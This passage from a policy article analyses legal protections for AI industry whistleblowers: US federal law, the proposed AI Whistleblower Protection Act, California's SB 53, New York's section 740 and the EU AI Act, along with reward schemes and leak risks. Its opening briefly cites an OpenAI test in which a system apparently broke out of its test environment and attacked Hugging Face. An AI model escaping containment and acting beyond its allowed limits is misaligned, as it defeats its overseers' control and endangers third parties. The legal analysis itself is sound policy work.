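Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, use the OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face as an example. If an employee had noticed beforehand that the system might break out of its test environment and had warned the government, it is unclear whether any federal law would have protected them. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only by federal employees. Private-sector workers have to rely on laws that cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most state laws also cover only reports of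 illegal conduct, though New York is an exception.

Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to extend the federal employees' standard to AI workers. They point out that the standard is decades old and that courts applying it have not required a catastrophe. In one well-known case, Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police, lost her job after telling the *Washington Post* that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe, but she eventually won it back. The appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how serious it would be.

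Those questions are harder to answer about AI than about police patrols. An engineer who reports that a model helped a tester plan a biological attack can describe a specific danger. But an engineer who warns that automating AI research may end in disaster years from now would probably not meet the standard's requirements on timing and likelihood, even if many experts agreed. The standard therefore covers much of the gap, but not the long-term fears that prompted several of the public warnings.

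The gap also narrows whenever a legislature gives developers new duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee who sees the company ignore its framework can report a violation of law. But the company writes its own framework, and if the framework permits the release of a dangerous model, the release may be legal.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

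The main U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors.

An "AI security vulnerability" is a security failure or lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology", by theft or otherwise. The technology must be at least comparable to the state of the art at the time. For example, a researcher's report that a frontier model's weights are on a poorly protected server could qualify, but the same report about a model several generations old might not.

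The bill defines an "AI violation" as either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second part covers much of the conduct that is dangerous but legal. It is a little narrower than supporters suggest, because the violation is the failure to respond to a danger, not the danger itself. An employee who is the first to notice a problem may therefore have nothing to report until the company has had some chance to act. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so courts would have to decide whether, for example, adding a new filter after a two-week delay was enough.

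Under the bill, workers could report misconduct to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they could tell a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believe has the authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. The bill does not list journalists, outside researchers or the public as recipients. It would also protect people who testify or help in an official investigation.

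A worker who faced retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor under the two-step rule for airline workers. If the department took more than 180 days to reach a final decision, the worker could move the case to federal court and ask for a jury. A successful worker would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and damages, including legal fees. Someone who earned $20,000 a month and won after 18 months would receive $720,000 in back pay before interest. The bill also forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", so it would presumably stop a company from cancelling a former employee's vested equity over a protected report.

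Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) highlights the bill's six-year time limit, which may be less generous than it looks. The limit applies to the court case, and a worker must complain to the department before going to court. The airline rules that would govern the complaint set a deadline of 90 days after the retaliation, so someone who took four months to find a lawyer might be unable to file a complaint or go to court.

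No contract could waive these rights, including an agreement to settle disputes in private arbitration first. A company that punished someone for reporting to Congress therefore could not use a confidentiality clause as a defence. But the ban protects only the rights in the bill, so a non-disparagement agreement could still forbid a former employee to criticise the company in a newspaper, as the OpenAI exit agreements did. The bill also does not forbid companies to put misleading clauses in their contracts, and a worker who has never heard of the law may obey them.

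The definition of an employer leaves some doubt about whether agency staff are protected. An employer is someone who pays a person for work provided to the payer. A tester who invoices an AI company directly is clearly protected. If a staffing agency pays the tester, the AI company may be able to argue that it is not the employer, even though it decides whether the tester can keep working there. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence. Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with adding contractors, but the original text already includes them.

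### The bill's progress in Congress

Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Encode AI, wrote to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the bill, to support it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* quotes their argument that earlier insiders had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the FRONTIER Act, co-sponsors the bill in the House.

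The bill had broad support, but its referral to Cassidy's committee in May 2025 was still its latest recorded action in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate skip a formal vote if no senator objects. The attempt failed, and Legal 500's account doesn't name an objector or give a reason. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

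On 29 September, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked a different AI bill, Mark Warner's proposal for an AI Safety Board, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Cruz said that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, that federal standards also had to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and that Congress should not legislate hastily. His first reason would hardly apply to Grassley's bill, which creates no new regulator and sets no technical standards, but the other two could apply to almost any AI bill.

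The defence bill is now the best chance of passing whistleblower protections, but in early December it was still unclear whether the amendment would stay in the bill. If it does not, Grassley's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends. Three of the six original sponsors are Democrats, so the coming Democratic majority should not end the effort.

### Laws already in force

California's SB 53 has protected some AI workers since January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting, or use a contract to prevent a report, if the employee reasonably believes that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The employee may report to the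 state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A data-centre engineer who happens to see an alarming test result is therefore not protected, and neither is a contractor. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. Earlier drafts had included contractors and unpaid advisers. The narrower definition does cover the people most likely to understand a safety failure, and it spares companies disputes with staff who know little about the subject. But employers decide who is responsible for risk, so a company could shrink the protected group by reorganising its teams. The definition also excludes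 the outside testers AI companies rely on, whose contracts are easy to end.

The rest of the law is stronger. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to the punishment, the company must justify the punishment with clear and convincing evidence. The employee can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, and if the company loses, the court can make it pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send the person who reported a monthly update and share reports with their directors every quarter. California workers not covered by this law can still use the state's general law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

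Federal pre-emption could weaken SB 53 indirectly. If Congress overrode the state's rules on safety frameworks and incident reports, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act would, employees might have few state violations left to report. The clause on catastrophic risk would then matter more.

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than SB 53 in some respects. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law covers employees, former employees and individual contractors in any industry. They can report a violation of law or a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Before going to a public body, they must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, unless the danger is imminent and serious.

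The state's Attorney General, Letitia James, has also invited workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies through a confidential portal, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The portal does not by itself widen workers' legal protection. James can act on their reports under the state's data security law, the federal law against computer hacking, her general powers and, from January 2027, the RAISE Act. All of these address violations of law. A worker who reported a dangerous but legal model might therefore keep their job under section 740 without the report leading to any action on the model.

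Utah almost joined these states. Its HB 286 would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would also have required safety plans and incident reports, so the White House may have opposed it for reasons that had little to do with whistleblowers.

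Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The Directive covers nearly everyone with a working connection to a company, including contractors, trainees, shareholders and job applicants. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach. Breaches include acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it, and people can also report breaches that haven't happened yet but are very likely.

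The Directive makes retaliation easier to prove than the American rules do. Once a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had good reasons. Each member state applies the Directive through its own law, however, so procedures and compensation vary. The European Commission's AI Office has had an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025.

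The AI Act covers more of the dangers a whistleblower might report than American law does. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, so a plainly dangerous frontier model is less likely to be legal in Europe. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Directive protects only reports about breaches, so it does not protect a worker whose fears fall outside the Act.

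### One warning under five sets of rules

Suppose a self-employed biologist tests models for a frontier developer. She finds that a new model gives a novice useful help with a dangerous pathogen. The model is due for release in nine days, and the company's framework allows this because the result falls just below the threshold the company set. She tells her manager, who replies that senior leaders have approved the release. She then tells a regulator and, a few days later, a journalist, and the company ends her contract.

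| Rules that apply | Telling the manager | Telling the regulator | Telling the journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current federal law | Probably not protected | Probably not protected | Not protected |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Protected if she reasonably believes the company is failing to respond to the danger | Protected on the same condition | Not protected |
| California's SB 53 | Not protected, because she is a contractor | Not protected | Not protected |
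| New York's section 740 | Protected | Protected, since she told the company first | Not protected |
| EU Directive and Article 87 | Protected if she reasonably believes the release would breach the AI Act | Protected on the same condition | Protected on that condition, if the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act |

If her contract made her an employee on the company's risk team in California, SB 53 would protect her first two reports, with no change in her evidence or the danger. The reports would qualify because help with a pathogen could easily threaten more than 50 people.

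Her conversation with the journalist could also damage her case over the earlier reports. Under Grassley's bill, the company could admit that those reports contributed to her firing and still win by proving that it would have fired anyone who leaked a confidential test result to the press. A worker who has already made a protected report therefore takes a considerable risk by going public.

None of these laws would delay the release while the authorities investigated her report. American whistleblower law can protect her income, but no federal agency in the United States has a general power to stop the release of a lawful model. The FRONTIER Act would create a power to do so for imminent catastrophic risks.

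SB 53 has been in force for eleven months and Article 87 for four. Courts have had little time to decide what terms such as "specific and substantial danger" mean for an AI model, so anyone applying these laws has to rely mainly on their wording.

### Paying for information

Protection from retaliation at best leaves a worker no worse off for reporting. Some laws also offer payment for useful reports. The SEC pays a whistleblower between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects when original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people.

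Grassley's bill offers whistleblowers no financial rewards. Legal 500 points to the False Claims Act as another possible source of money. The Act lets a person who exposes fraud against the federal government sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. This could help an employee whose company sold the government a model with false claims about its safety. The SEC's whistleblower reward programme could also apply if a company misled investors about its safety practices. In 2024 the SEC penalised two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI, but the penalties totalled $400,000, well below the level at which rewards begin.

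The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would apply the SEC's whistleblower model to chip smuggling. People who report violations of the export controls on AI chips would receive between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting fines, the same range as in the SEC's program. The maximum civil fine for an export violation is generally twice the value of the transaction, so a clerk at a reseller who exposed a $10 million shipment could receive between $2 million and $6 million if the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed and collected the full fine.

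Chip smuggling suits a whistleblower reward programme because a report can name a shipment and a warehouse for investigators to check. Many of the people who know about diverted chips work for small firms in Southeast Asia, where American protection against retaliation does little for them but money may be a strong incentive. Someone who packed the crates may also know where a chip went, whereas location checks show only that it has stopped reporting.

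Rewards paid as a share of a fine are a poor fit for safety warnings about lawful models, because there is no fine to share. Even when a model breaks the law, the reward may be too small. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and 30 percent of that is $300,000. By comparison, Daniel Kokotajlo risked equity worth at least $1.7 million when he left OpenAI. To pay for warnings about lawful models, a legislature would have to set aside a fund and decide what each warning was worth without a penalty to base the amount on.

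There is reasonable evidence that paying whistleblowers brings in more reports. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 large American fraud cases. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act's rewards are often available because the government pays many of the bills, and 14 percent in other industries. Health care also differs from those industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

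The quality of paid reports is harder to judge. Britain's financial regulators reviewed the American schemes in 2014 and found no empirical evidence that payment had increased the number or quality of reports. Later research is more favourable. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that stronger financial incentives under the False Claims Act increased the number of lawsuits, the share that the government joined and the share that ended in a settlement. If money had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

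Rewards still create work for the agency that pays them. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It rewarded 47 people that year, mostly for older tips. A small export agency would struggle with a fraction of that volume unless Congress also paid for staff to read the reports.

Critics also worry that rewards encourage workers to skip internal channels, or to delay reporting while the violation and the likely fine grow. The SEC's rules address the first problem by giving a worker who reports internally 120 days to go to the SEC and still be treated as having reported on the original date. Delay is more worrying for AI, because it could allow harm that no later fine would undo. An agency could reduce the award for anyone who waited without good reason, as the SEC already can.

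### Weak claims and leaks

Employers most often object that broad protection invites weak claims. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" is flexible, so an engineer who lost an argument over a release could call the decision dangerous and become difficult to dismiss. AI companies settle such disagreements every week, and if any of them could lead to a jury trial, managers might hesitate to dismiss people who do their jobs badly.

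The reasonable-belief standard excludes some of these claims, since the worker has to describe a danger that other informed people would recognise. An employer with good records can also defend an ordinary dismissal. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly examined the two-step rule's first three years at listed companies and found that workers had won only 3.6 percent of the cases decided in the initial investigation. Some of those claims were surely weak, and the figure leaves out settlements, but such a low rate gives little support to the fear that anyone who invokes such a law becomes impossible to dismiss. A bigger risk may be that workers rely on a law under which they will probably lose.

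Leaks are a harder problem for AI than for most industries, because a report about a dangerous capability may contain instructions for using it. Grassley's bill protects only lawful acts, so an employee who stole model weights to prove a point could not rely on it. It also limits outside reports to government bodies, but these include "any Member of Congress", which means 535 offices, many without a secure way to receive technical secrets. The other recipients could pass sensitive material to a small unit with cleared staff, which would reduce this risk. The bill could also prevent some leaks, since it protects employees who report poor security at their company.

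Workers whose reports contain trade secrets also risk being sued for disclosing them. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret to the government in confidence, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. An engineer who uses secret test results to warn about a danger that breaks no law may therefore not be protected. Grassley's bill would forbid the employer to punish that engineer at work, but it contains no explicit immunity from a trade-secret lawsuit. The threat of a lawsuit could deter people from reporting almost as much as the threat of dismissal. The Whistleblower Directive does include this immunity, for people who reasonably believed that they had to disclose the secret to reveal a breach.

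### Warnings to the wrong recipient

Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that protection should cover a warning whichever channel the worker chooses, and that American law punishes people who report to the wrong audience. The Supreme Court's decision in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) supports the second point. Paul Somers reported suspected securities violations to senior managers, as most companies ask their staff to do, and his employer dismissed him. The Court held unanimously that the anti-retaliation rule in the 2010 law that created the SEC's rewards did not cover him, because he had not reported to the SEC.

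Grassley's bill avoids that problem by protecting internal reports and reports to government officials equally. It still doesn't protect disclosures to the press, which is reasonable insofar as a mistaken or sensitive warning does less harm when a regulator receives it than when a newspaper publishes it.

But the official channels have a mixed record on AI. OpenAI dropped its exit terms within days of a news report, while the complaint to the SEC about its agreements has had no known result. A law that never protects disclosures to the press relies entirely on officials, who may lack the staff, legal power or political freedom to act. This matters more when the President has dismissed fears about AI as a conspiracy and the companies are among the most valuable in the country.

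The European rule is a sensible compromise. It protects workers who go public after telling the authorities, if the authorities have taken no appropriate action, normally within three months. Workers can go public sooner if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach. "A Right to Warn" asked companies for a similar rule. A model may be released well before three months have passed, so AI workers would often have to rely on the exception for imminent danger, and a court might later disagree that the danger was imminent. An American version could set a shorter deadline for warnings about a model that is close to release. It could also protect only disclosures of what the public needs to know, which would exclude model weights and instructions for causing harm.
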